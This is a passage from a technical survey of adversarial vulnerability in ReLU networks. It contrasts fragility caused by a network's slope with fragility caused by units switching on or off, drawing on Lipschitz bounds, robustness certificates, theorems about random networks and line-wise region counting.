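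For a network with one hidden layer, a tighter bound considers the two weight matrices together. It takes the largest norm of W₂ diag(s) W₁ over every possible list s of ones and zeros, one per hidden unit. This is the slope formula from the previous section, maximised over activation patterns. For |x|, it gives the correct value of 1, because the two units' slopes cancel when both are on. But some of the patterns it considers may not occur for any input. Take

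$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

This function is flat between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 elsewhere. The first unit is on only above 1 and the second only below −1, so they are never on together, but the bound includes that case and gives 2. Checking every on/off pattern also becomes impractical for more than a few dozen units, so the method that Huster and colleagues examined replaces the maximum with a larger number that is easier to compute.

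### Normalisation layers

Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which can be very steep even when every weight matrix has a small norm. Batch normalisation, a common type, rescales each feature using its values across a batch of inputs. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version that omits the usual subtraction of the mean. This version divides the vector of a feature's values across the batch by its length, which magnifies small differences when the vector is short.

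They proved that, for every depth n, some choice of weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$C\,e^{\gamma n},$$

where C and γ are positive and do not depend on n. All the weight matrices in the proof are orthogonal, which means that they preserve lengths. Their norms therefore multiply to 1 at every depth, and the growth comes from the normalisation layers, which a valid product bound would have to include.

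The proof follows two batches that start very close together. One is rank-deficient, meaning that some of its rows are linear combinations of the others, and the other differs just enough to have full rank. With suitable weights, repeated normalisation spreads out the rows of the second batch until they are far from being linear combinations of one another, while the first batch remains rank-deficient. The two outputs therefore end up a fixed distance apart, even though the gap between the inputs shrinks exponentially with depth.

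The network in this proof has linear activations, so it has no units that can switch. Its Lipschitz constant can still become enormous, which shows that a large constant does not imply activation switching. Soleymani and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks and to batch normalisation with the mean subtracted.

The theorem covers the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it, and its Lipschitz constant describes changes to a whole batch. In ordinary use, a trained network normalises with stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, so each batch normalisation layer is a fixed affine function and the theorem does not directly apply. Soleymani and colleagues also tested their mechanism on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Noise that added new singular directions to the input reduced accuracy and margins much more than equally strong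 noise confined to the directions already present. This supports the mechanism, but tests with random noise give little information about how far an attacker could exploit it.

### The exact local constant

A local Lipschitz constant excludes steep regions that a small perturbation cannot reach. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the constant over an open set, such as a ball without its surface, equals the largest norm of the generalised Jacobian in that set. For a margin, which has a single output, the generalised Jacobian is the gradient wherever the gradient exists. On a border between linear regions, it contains the gradients of the adjoining regions and all their weighted averages. No average is longer than the longest gradient in it, so the borders never raise the maximum. The local constant of a ReLU network's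 margin is therefore the steepest slope among the linear regions that overlap the ball.

This constant includes the effect of switching and applies only inside its ball. If K_r is the constant on a ball of radius r, the guaranteed distance is the smaller of r and m(x)/K_r. At A, a ball of radius 0.1 has a constant of 1 and guarantees a distance of 0.1. Any larger ball reaches past the switch, which raises the constant to 30 and reduces the guarantee to 0.033. Even an exact constant can therefore give a poor guarantee, because it does not depend on how far away in the ball the steep region begins.

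Using a separate constant for each distance recovers some of this information. A perturbation of length R lowers the margin by at most

$$\int_0^R K_r\,dr .$$

At A, this allows the margin to fall by 0.1 over the first 0.1 of distance and by 30 per unit of distance after that. The remaining margin of 0.9 would then reach zero after another 0.03, which gives a guarantee of 0.13, close to the true distance of 0.133.

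Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is difficult in large networks. Earlier work had shown that computing the global L2 constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that even a rough approximation is hard for the L1 and L-infinity norms. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. This hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time.

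Jordan and Dimakis's own algorithm, LipMIP, finds the exact value by mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. They do not expect it to work on very large image classifiers and see it mainly as a way to check how accurate faster estimates are.

The slope that software assigns to a ReLU at zero matters more here than it did for the integral along a path. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

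$$2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 and would therefore report a slope of 2 at x = 0. One wrong value at a single point leaves an integral unchanged, but it can change a maximum. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this problem cannot arise if a network is in "general position", a condition on how the sets where different units switch intersect. Almost every choice of parameters satisfies it.

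### Guarantees within one linear region

The guarantee that separates slope from switching most clearly uses only the linear region that contains the input. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compute two distances. If z_j is the value that unit j receives before its ReLU, and m_c is the margin over competing class c, they are

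$$d_{\text{switch}}=\min_j\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert},\qquad d_{\text{slope}}=\min_c\frac{m_c(x)}{\lVert\nabla m_c(x)\rVert}.$$

The first distance is the stability radius. Every z_j is affine inside the region, so dividing its size by its slope gives the distance at which it would reach zero, and the smallest of these distances is the distance to the region's border. The second distance is how far away the decision would change if the slopes at x held everywhere. The gradient norms are again Euclidean lengths for L2 perturbations and sums of absolute values for L-infinity ones. Both distances take little more computation than evaluating the network.

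No perturbation shorter than both the slope distance and the stability radius can change the decision. If the slope distance is smaller, it is the exact length of the shortest adversarial perturbation, because the region contains no closer decision boundary and every point outside the region is farther away. This perturbation switches no units, so the input has Lipschitz vulnerability. If the stability radius is smaller, it is only a lower bound on the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation, because the theorem does not cover what happens after the first unit switches.

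At B, the distance to the nearest activation switch is 0.02 and the slope distance is 0.0133. The slope distance is smaller and therefore exact. At A, these distances are 0.1 and 1, so the guarantee is 0.1, a quarter less than the true distance of 0.133. The slope distance alone would not be a valid guarantee at A, because it exceeds the true distance.

Switching causes the failure at A, but a stability radius smaller than the slope distance does not prove this, because the first switch may be harmless. A third input to the same network, C = (−0.99, 0.12), shows why. Both units are on, the margin is 1.39 and the gradient is (−1, −30), as at B. The unit with input x₁ turns off if x₁ falls by 0.01, so the stability radius is 0.01. The slope distance is 0.046, so the one-region guarantee, which is the smaller of the two, is 0.01. But the shortest adversarial perturbation increases x₂ and very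 slightly increases x₁, which moves the input away from both switching boundaries. It has length 0.046 and switches neither unit, so C has Lipschitz vulnerability despite its smaller stability radius. The global Lipschitz constant also gives a guarantee of 0.046 here, more than four times the one-region guarantee.

Croce and colleagues trained nine networks in the ordinary way, three each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. They counted the test images for which the slope distance was smaller than the distance to the nearest switch under the L2 norm. The highest share in any network was 1.12%, and the three convolutional networks had none. At almost every image, then, some unit switches before the starting slope would change the decision. This does not mean that almost every adversarial perturbation works by switching, because a network with a thousand hidden units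 has a thousand chances of a nearby switch, and most of those units may have little effect on the margin or switch in a direction that the attacker does not take.

Where the exact case applies, it can be used to check attacks. In a traffic-sign network trained to keep switches away from the data, Croce and colleagues found the exact shortest perturbation for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. They compared these with perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that searches for small perturbations. The attack's perturbations were at least 10% longer than necessary for 2,330 images, at least 20% longer for 1,145, and 235% longer for one. The shortest perturbation in these cases is a single step along the gradient of the relevant margin, so a strong attack can overestimate robustness even when no unit needs to switch. The attack also took nearly ten times as long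 as the exact method.

Stable units also make it easier to verify a network beyond a single region. A mixed-integer solver can decide whether any perturbation within a budget succeeds, but it slows down mainly because of units that can be on or off within that budget. Croce and colleagues gave a solver up to two minutes for each of 1,000 MNIST images. It took almost 2,000 minutes in total for an ordinary network, and between 35 and 79 minutes for networks trained to keep activation switches far from the inputs.

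### Keeping only some units off

Requiring every unit to keep its state is too strict, because one harmless unit near its switching point can reduce the guarantee almost to zero. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) requires only a chosen set of s inactive units to stay off and lets all other units switch. When a perturbation is small enough that the chosen units are certain to stay off, the network behaves exactly like a smaller network without them. The smaller network is still nonlinear, but its weight matrices are the original ones with rows and columns removed, which can never increase a matrix's norm.

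Two quantities describe the result. The radius r(x, s) is a distance within which the chosen units stay off. The Lipschitz scale ℓ(x, s) limits how fast the last hidden layer's output can change within that radius. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the decision stays the same for any L2 perturbation of length at most

$$\min\left\{r(x,s),\ \frac{m(x)}{2\,\lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert\,\ell(x,s)}\right\},$$

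where m(x) is the smallest margin over any competing class and W_out is the output layer's weight matrix. The factor of 2 allows the predicted class's score to fall while another class's score rises.

A larger s removes more of the network, which reduces the scale, but it also reduces the radius because the set must include units closer to switching on. With s = 0, no unit has to stay off, so the radius is infinite and the scale is the product of the full layer norms, which gives the ordinary global guarantee. The best s lies between these extremes and depends on the input.

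In a single layer, the best set of a given size contains the units farthest from turning on. In a deep network, s is a list with one number per layer, and trying every combination would take too long, so Muthukumar and Sulam test one perturbation length at a time. For each length, their algorithm goes through the layers in order, finds the most units guaranteed to stay off, and uses the reduced norms to bound the perturbation's size at the next layer. If the margin is large enough, the length is safe and the search tries a longer one. They proved that, for ordinary fully connected networks, no other choice of s could certify a length that this test rejects.

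A fourth input, D = (−0.99, 0), shows the advantage of Theorem 1. The x₁ unit is close to turning off, which limits the one-region guarantee to 0.01. Theorem 1 allows that unit to switch and requires only that the x₂ unit, which is off, stay off. The x₂ unit stays off up to a distance of 0.1. The margin is 1.99, the reduced matrix has norm 1, and the output weights have norm √10, so the second term is about 0.31 and Theorem 1's guarantee is 0.1.

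The table compares the guarantees at all four inputs under the L2 norm.

| Input | Source of fragility | Shortest adversarial perturbation | Margin over global constant | One-region guarantee | Muthukumar and Sulam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0) | switching | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B = (0, 0.12) | slope | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0063 |
| C = (−0.99, 0.12) | slope | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
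| D = (−0.99, 0) | switching | 0.166 | 0.066 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

None of the three guarantees is best at every input. At B and C both units are on, so Muthukumar and Sulam's method has nothing to remove and reverts to the product bound. The factor of 2 then halves the result, which is unnecessary here because only one of the network's scores changes.

Theorem 1 also separates the two sources less cleanly than the one-region guarantee does. Its second term limits the combined effect of the starting slope and any switching among the remaining units, so if that term is the smaller one, either source could cause the eventual failure.

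The method's practical benefit depends on how many units are off. In a trained two-layer MNIST network, Muthukumar and Sulam found that no test input activated more than half the units in either layer. They report that, in typical settings, the reduced Lipschitz scale was two to three times smaller than the global constant.

They then compared the new method's certificates with those of FastLip and RecurJac, which bound each entry of the gradient over a ball. The networks had two hidden layers of 500 units and were trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For networks trained without a special penalty, RecurJac certified the most inputs, and the new method did about as well as FastLip. When a training penalty kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular, the new method gave the best certificates on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN, while the other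 two became much weaker. The new method was also considerably faster. The experiments did not include convolutional networks or larger datasets such as ImageNet.

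## Proofs about slope and switching in random and trained networks

A linear classifier has no units to switch, so any fragility it has comes from its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how the effect of that slope grows with the number of input values. Suppose an attacker changes each of n input values by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. Every change then pushes the output the same way, and the total effect is

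$$\varepsilon\,n\,\bar w,$$

where w̄ is the average size of the weights.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. If every weight has size 0.05 and each input value changes by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8, more than twice the margin of 2.1 in the cat-and-dog example. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical effect is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09. The two perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity norms, but the aligned one is about 55 (√3,072) times as effective. Goodfellow and colleagues say that training on random noise does little against attacks for the same reason, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed weight vector is zero.

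The effect grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size as n grows. In practice, units with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, which keeps their outputs moderate. Smaller weights shrink both effects equally, so the factor of √n between them remains.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

Several groups have extended this argument to nonlinear networks with random weights, which resemble networks at the start of training. Bartlett and colleagues explain the basic idea with a random linear function, whose output is the dot product of its gradient and the input. In d dimensions, a random gradient is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input, so the output is typically about 1/√d of the product of their lengths. A perturbation along the gradient changes the output by the full product of the perturbation's length and the gradient's, so a perturbation about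 1/√d as long as the input can cancel the output. At d = 3,072, that is 1.8% of the input's length.

Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that gradient descent finds similarly small perturbations in random ReLU networks if each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed most of this restriction for networks with one hidden layer. Their network is

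$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each output weight a is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each weight vector w are normal with variance 1/d, so w has length about 1. The sign of f is the decision, and the absolute value of f is the margin. For an input of length √d, both f and its gradient are of order 1. A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore changes the sign with high probability. The proof requires k to exceed a power of log d but allows it to grow as fast as exp(d^0.24).

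Bubeck and colleagues add that a step along the sum of all the vectors a·w would also work. This is the direction the gradient would have if every unit were on, so it is the same for every input. An attacker only needs to choose its sign and doesn't need to know which units are on. About half the units are on at a typical input, so this direction is at roughly 45° to the true gradient. By the linear prediction, the step must be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

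Bartlett and colleagues proved a version for any fixed number of layers. The widths may rise and fall, provided the narrowest layer is not too small compared with a power of the logarithm of the widest. The proof bounds how much each layer contributes to the change in gradient. How hard each bound is to prove depends on the narrowest earlier layer, because the input affects later layers only through it. The guaranteed perturbation is still of order 1/√d relative to the input, but its constant grows exponentially with depth.

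Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random network with at least d³ layers, all of a suitable width, computes a nearly constant function on inputs of length 1, with probability at least 0.9. The sign is then the same for every input, so no adversarial example exists. This happens because each random ReLU layer tends to bring different inputs closer in direction. For two perpendicular inputs, Bartlett and colleagues' formula for the expected inner products gives angles of about 71°, 60° and 53° after one, two and three layers. The theorem requires about 29 billion layers for CIFAR-10, so it does not apply to any practical network. How sensitivity changes between the two extremes of depth remains open.

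*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper bound on width, so its result also covers the infinite-width limit. It allows almost any continuous activation, including ReLU. The gradient at x depends on the first-layer weights through each unit's input at x, which determines the unit's slope, and through the weights' components perpendicular to x. Those components are independent of the units' inputs, and the proof relies on this to treat them as fresh random values.

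Unlike the earlier proofs, their proof shows near-linearity only along the gradient direction. This is enough to attribute the perturbation in that direction to the slope, since the split into slope and switching uses only the gradients along the path. But it does not rule out a shorter adversarial perturbation in another direction that works by switching. The proofs that cover a whole ball around the input do, because no direction in the ball can be much steeper than the starting gradient.

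Montanari and Wu also show that the input's scale can matter. If the activation function is zero below 1 and the input's Euclidean norm is much smaller than √d, every unit is off and far from its threshold, so a small perturbation does not change the output.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves the same kind of result for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image. This reuse makes the entries of a layer's matrix dependent on one another, so Daniely and Mehalel split the inputs into frequency components on which each layer acts separately. If the depth is fixed and the layers do not widen too quickly, one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. For a random linear function, no perturbation of a smaller order would work. Throughout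 the relevant ball, the gradient changes by at most a third of its guaranteed length. Because the proof requires a smooth activation, this bound limits curvature and does not cover ReLU switching, though they conjecture that similar methods would work for ReLU.

### Why so much switching has so little effect

Units do switch on the way to these adversarial examples. Take Bubeck and colleagues' network with a very large number of hidden units, an input x of length √d, and a perturbation of length 1 that is perpendicular to x and independent of the weights. Since each unit's weight vector points in a random direction, the probability that a unit switches is the angle between the two inputs divided by π:

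$$p=\frac{\arctan(1/\sqrt d)}{\pi}.$$

At d = 3,072, √d is 55.4 and p is 0.0057. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, about 57 would switch.

The gradient is the sum of a·w/√k over the units that are on. Because the signs of a are random, the cross terms average to zero and the squared lengths simply add. Half the units are on, so the gradient's squared length is about 1/2. The change in gradient is a similar sum over the units that switch, with a squared length of about p. Relative to the original gradient, the change therefore has length

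$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1/2}}=\sqrt{2p}=\sqrt{0.0115}\approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. The same calculation for MNIST and for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels shows both effects shrinking as the dimension grows.

| Input values | Length of input | Units that switch | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 3,072 | 55 | 0.57% | 11% |
| 150,528 | 388 | 0.08% | 4% |

The cancellation depends on the random signs. If the 57 contributions in the 10,000-unit network all pointed the same way, they would change the gradient by about 80% of its length.

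An attacker's perturbation follows the gradient, which depends on the weights, so the calculation above does not cover it. If the 11% figure did hold along that perturbation, the switching part would be at most 11% of the slope part, and it would reach 11% only if the whole change in gradient lay along the path. Bubeck and colleagues cover the attacker's choice by bounding the change in gradient for all perturbations up to a given length at once. They prove the bound on a fine grid of perturbations and then extend it to the gaps between grid points.

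With a smooth activation, the gradient cannot change much between neighbouring grid points. A ReLU can switch between two grid points however close they are, so the proof counts the units that could switch. In the wide case, at most 4d units could switch near any grid point. Their combined effect on the gradient is of order √(d/k), up to logarithmic factors, which is small when there are many more units than input values. When there are fewer units, the proof instead counts those that start close enough to zero to switch.

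These theorems describe behavior as the dimension grows, and their constants are too loose to be informative about real images. For d = 3,072, a million hidden units and perturbations of length up to 1, Bubeck and colleagues' bound on the change in gradient is about 66, while the gradient's length is about 0.7. Their experiments give more direct evidence at realistic sizes. For each architecture, they took 100 random ReLU networks and 100 inputs and searched along the gradient for a change of sign. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and hidden units, they found one every time. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed more of both to reach 100%.

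The search allowed step sizes of up to 20 times the gradient, a distance of about 14. This is longer than the input itself when d is 50, so success at such small dimensions is weak evidence. The scaling is stronger evidence: the average step size needed and the gradient's length both stayed roughly constant as d increased, while the input's length grew with √d.

### Three distance scales

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of perturbation around an input of length √d. Macroscopic perturbations are about as long as the input, and the function may be complicated over such distances. Mesoscopic perturbations are much shorter than √d, and the gradient is nearly constant over these distances. Typical adversarial perturbations, with a length of about 1, are mesoscopic. For ReLU networks, there is also a microscopic scale, with perturbations much shorter than 1.

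*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* uses "microscopic" more strictly, for distances at which no ReLU switches and the network is exactly affine. These distances are tiny in a wide network. In the 10,000-unit example, each unit's distance from its switching point is about the size of a standard normal value, but the smallest of these distances averages about 0.000125. The nearest switch is thousands of times closer than the adversarial example. Nearby switches, like those Croce and colleagues found in trained networks, are therefore compatible with a nearly constant gradient.

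ReLU and smooth networks also approach linearity at different rates. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes at most in proportion to the length of the perturbation. In the ReLU calculation, it changes in proportion to the square root of that length, so a perturbation of 0.01 still changes the gradient by about 1%. A ReLU network can therefore be almost linear at the adversarial distance even though its gradient changes noticeably at much shorter distances.

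### What carries over to trained networks

Training adjusts the weights together, so the signs and directions that cancel in a random network may not cancel after training. A few strong units may then account for most of the change in gradient. Bartlett and colleagues do not establish whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

Some of the random initialization survives training if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Gradient descent updates each first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of the training inputs. These updates lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved in 2023 that two-layer networks in this setting have adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the subspace.

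*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proves that such networks are also nearly linear in these directions. It considers a network with one hidden layer, trained only in its first layer, on data in an ℓ-dimensional subspace. For a perturbation of length up to R perpendicular to the data, it limits the change in the perpendicular part of the gradient. If the layer is wide enough, this limit is of order

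$$\frac{LR}{\sqrt{d-\ell}},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here L is the fastest rate at which the activation's slope can change. The perpendicular part of the gradient itself has a length of at least about β, the activation's smallest slope. Only this part affects the margin along such a perturbation, so when R is much smaller than √(d − ℓ), the slope part dominates.

The paper calls its model a ReLU network, but the proof assumes that L is finite and β is positive. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which passes on a fraction of each negative input, meets both conditions. An ordinary ReLU meets neither, and as the smooth activation approaches an ordinary ReLU, L grows until the bound is useless. The theorem therefore supports the slope account for smooth networks but does not bound the effect of switching in ReLU networks. It also does not cover perturbations within the data subspace, where training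 has changed the weights.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, question how much of this effect remains after long training. If a two-layer ReLU network trained on a standard classification loss converges, its weight vectors approach, up to scale, weighted sums of the training inputs. When the data lie exactly in a subspace, those sums have no part perpendicular to it, so the perpendicular part of the weights left over from random initialisation becomes negligible. Haldar and colleagues accept that real training stops after finitely many steps and that initialisation may still matter.

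One theorem covers ReLU networks trained to convergence. The data form clusters, each with a small random offset from a shared low-dimensional subspace. During training, these offsets enter the weights and act like extra constants, but an attacker can use them to change the output. One direction that works is the sum of the offsets' components perpendicular to the subspace, each with the sign of its cluster's label. The L-infinity size of the perturbation needed in this direction goes to zero as the gap between the input dimension and the subspace dimension grows. The theorem bounds the perturbation's length but not how much the gradient changes along it, so it does not show whether slope or switching is responsible.

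Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the gap by adding grey borders to MNIST images. The borders add input values but no information. As the borders grew, the L2 perturbation needed to reduce a convolutional network to a given low accuracy became smaller, then levelled off. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in images with 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed, but networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks.

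The border experiment is stronger evidence for their explanation than the resolution experiment. In the resolution experiment, the attacker could change more pixels by the same amount, so Goodfellow and colleagues' dimension argument predicts greater vulnerability even without a gap. An L2 budget, by contrast, does not grow with the number of pixels. Neither experiment measured the slope part separately.

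Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022, without assumptions about subspaces, that training leads two-layer ReLU networks to non-robust solutions. According to Montanari and Wu, the proof assumes that training converges to a network that classifies all its training examples correctly, and that there are at most about √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55, while the training set has 50,000 images.

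### Where steep directions may come from

Some explanations concern why a trained classifier is steep in directions that people consider irrelevant. Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account (2016) attributes adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies at a small angle to the data. Imagine two classes at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, with x₂ = 0 for every example. The classifier

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10x_2$$

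labels them all correctly, as would the same classifier without the second term. But the second term raises the slope from 1 to about 10 and brings the boundary within 0.1 of each example. Moving along the data leaves this steepness hidden. The function is linear, so tilting explains both the size and the direction of a slope without any switching. The subspace theorems describe two ways in which training could leave such a second term in place, through leftover initial weights or small offsets between clusters.

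Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give another explanation for the slope in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Through superposition, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. It assigns the features directions that are not perpendicular, so they interfere with one another.

For example, suppose a linear network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions, using the directions right, up, left and down. If it reads out each class along the same direction, the margin of class 1 over class 2 is

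$$x_1-x_2-x_3+x_4.$$

Increasing the evidence for class 3 lowers this margin as much as increasing the evidence for class 2 does. If each class had its own dimension, the margin would be x₁ − x₂. Superposition raises the slope from √2 to 2, which shortens the perturbation needed to reduce a margin of 1 to zero from 0.71 to 0.5.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best L2 direction for a general two-layer linear network of this kind. They trained such networks on artificial data and compared this direction with perturbations found by PGD. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. Much of this agreement is expected because the best direction in a linear network is the margin's gradient. The theory explains that gradient in terms of interference. It also suggests why attacks transfer between models.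 The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the models' features became more similarly arranged. The derivation has no activations, so it does not cover switching, and Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. Normalisation layers can add slope separately.

A third explanation concerns distance. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class have only about 20. They argue that such a large set must pass close to almost every image. To illustrate this, they model the set as a random ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

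$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where R_eff is a measure of the ellipsoid's average radius. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is still an L2 distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so the toy model explains the trend better than the size of real adversarial perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues did find, across 18 networks, that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

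This account does not distinguish slope from switching. A nearby boundary means the margin falls to zero over a short distance, but the fall could begin immediately or only after some units switch. The same is true of proofs that use the geometry of high-dimensional spheres to show that most random inputs lie near a decision boundary. Montanari and Wu point out that such arguments explain why adversarial examples are common but not why a simple gradient step finds them.

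## Measurements and attacks on trained networks

In a random network, many units switch on or off between an input and its adversarial example, but the effects of these switches on the gradient mostly cancel. Training could undo that cancellation, so the balance between slope and switching has to be measured in trained networks. The most direct approach is to record how the network behaves along the straight line from an image to its perturbed version.

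### Finding every crossing on a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that divides a line through a network's input space into the pieces on which the network is affine. The paper illustrates it with a one-layer network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and computes a loan-approval score and a premium. On the line from age 20 and income 30 to age 30 and income 50, the first unit's input rises from −1 to 2, so the unit turns on a third of the way along, at age 23.3. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so that unit turns off two thirds of the way along, at age 26.7. These two switches divide the line into three affine pieces.

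In a deeper network, the first layer maps each piece of the input line to another straight segment. ExactLine finds the second layer's crossings on those segments and maps their positions back to the input line. An affine function preserves proportions, so a crossing 40% of the way along a segment lies 40% of the way along the corresponding piece of the input line. The algorithm then repeats this for each later layer.

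For a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, ExactLine divides a line through the input space into a number of linear pieces that is at most of order dˡ. The corresponding limit for an earlier method, which follows whole regions of the input space, is of order (2ᵈ)ˡ. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units kept the same state along a line, which kept the number of pieces manageable. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour on ImageNet networks with very large max-pooling layers.

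An exact method can find changes in a network's output that sampling misses. On one line through the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a longer stretch of "weak left". The sampled points had all fallen outside it.

### Counting regions and comparing gradients

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to test the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They took its basic assumption to be that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. For each test image, they drew a line to an FGSM version that the network classified differently, counted the network's affine pieces along it and divided by the line's length. They did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. For one photograph of a bird, the FGSM line had about 213 pieces per unit of length and the random line about 129.

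The table gives the ratio of the two densities. PGD training uses PGD examples as training data, and DiffAI is a training method designed for provable robustness.

| Dataset | Training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | normal | 1.36 | 0.99–1.76 |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92–1.38 |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 | 0.97–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | normal | 1.78 | 1.60–2.02 |
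| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 | 1.47–2.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 | 1.65–2.10 |

On CIFAR-10, a line in the FGSM direction clearly crosses more regions than one in a random direction. The difference is smaller on MNIST, where the FGSM line crossed fewer regions than the random one in about a quarter of cases for the normal and PGD-trained networks, and in more than half for the DiffAI network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur accepted that the linear explanation could hold without a shared region, because a line could cross many regions with almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece of the line, and weighted each error by the size of the piece. The error averaged more than 250% over all the images. They concluded that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

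The region count rules out the literal version of that assumption. But Goodfellow and colleagues also applied their explanation to sigmoid networks, which they describe as tuned to operate mostly in a nearly linear range. A sigmoid network is smooth and has no separate linear regions, so the explanation cannot require two inputs to share one.

The count may also be higher in the FGSM direction because the step follows the gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. Following it therefore tends to change those units' inputs more than a random step of the same size would, which makes them more likely to cross zero. This would raise the count even if the crossings hardly affected the margin.

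The effect of the crossings depends on the size and sign of the change each one makes to the margin's rate of change. Suppose a path has 300 evenly spaced crossings and each changes this rate by the same magnitude, Δ. If every change lowers the rate, the switching part is about −150Δ. If the signs are random, its typical size is about 10Δ. The density of regions therefore limits the switching part only if the change at each crossing is also limited, and even then the limit may be far too high.

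### Why a large gradient error need not affect the margin

The gradient error is closer to what the linear explanation is about, but it compares whole gradients, while the margin depends only on the gradient's component along the path. A made-up network with one unit shows the difference:

$$m(x_1,x_2)=1-x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_1+6x_2-0.05).$$

At (0, 0), the unit is off, the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so FGSM increases only x₁. At x₁ = 0.5, the unit turns on and the gradient becomes (−1.1, −6). The margin reaches zero at x₁ ≈ 0.95. The gradient error averages about 286% over this path, but the slope part still accounts for 95% of the fall in margin, because the gradient changes almost entirely in the x₂ direction and the path moves only along x₁.

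The gradient error does indicate a vulnerability in another direction. Raising x₂ alone by 0.175 also changes the decision, and the resulting fall comes entirely from switching. An attacker who recomputed the gradient after crossing the activation boundary would find this shorter perturbation. The input has activation-switching vulnerability when classified by its shortest adversarial perturbation, even though the FGSM perturbation succeeds through slope.

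In an image network, a gradient error of 250% can come with a small or a large switching part, depending on the direction in which the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has normally distributed entries and changes along the FGSM path by an average of 2.5 times its own length. The switching part is typically about 6% of the slope part if the change points in a random direction, but about three times the slope part if the change lies along the path.

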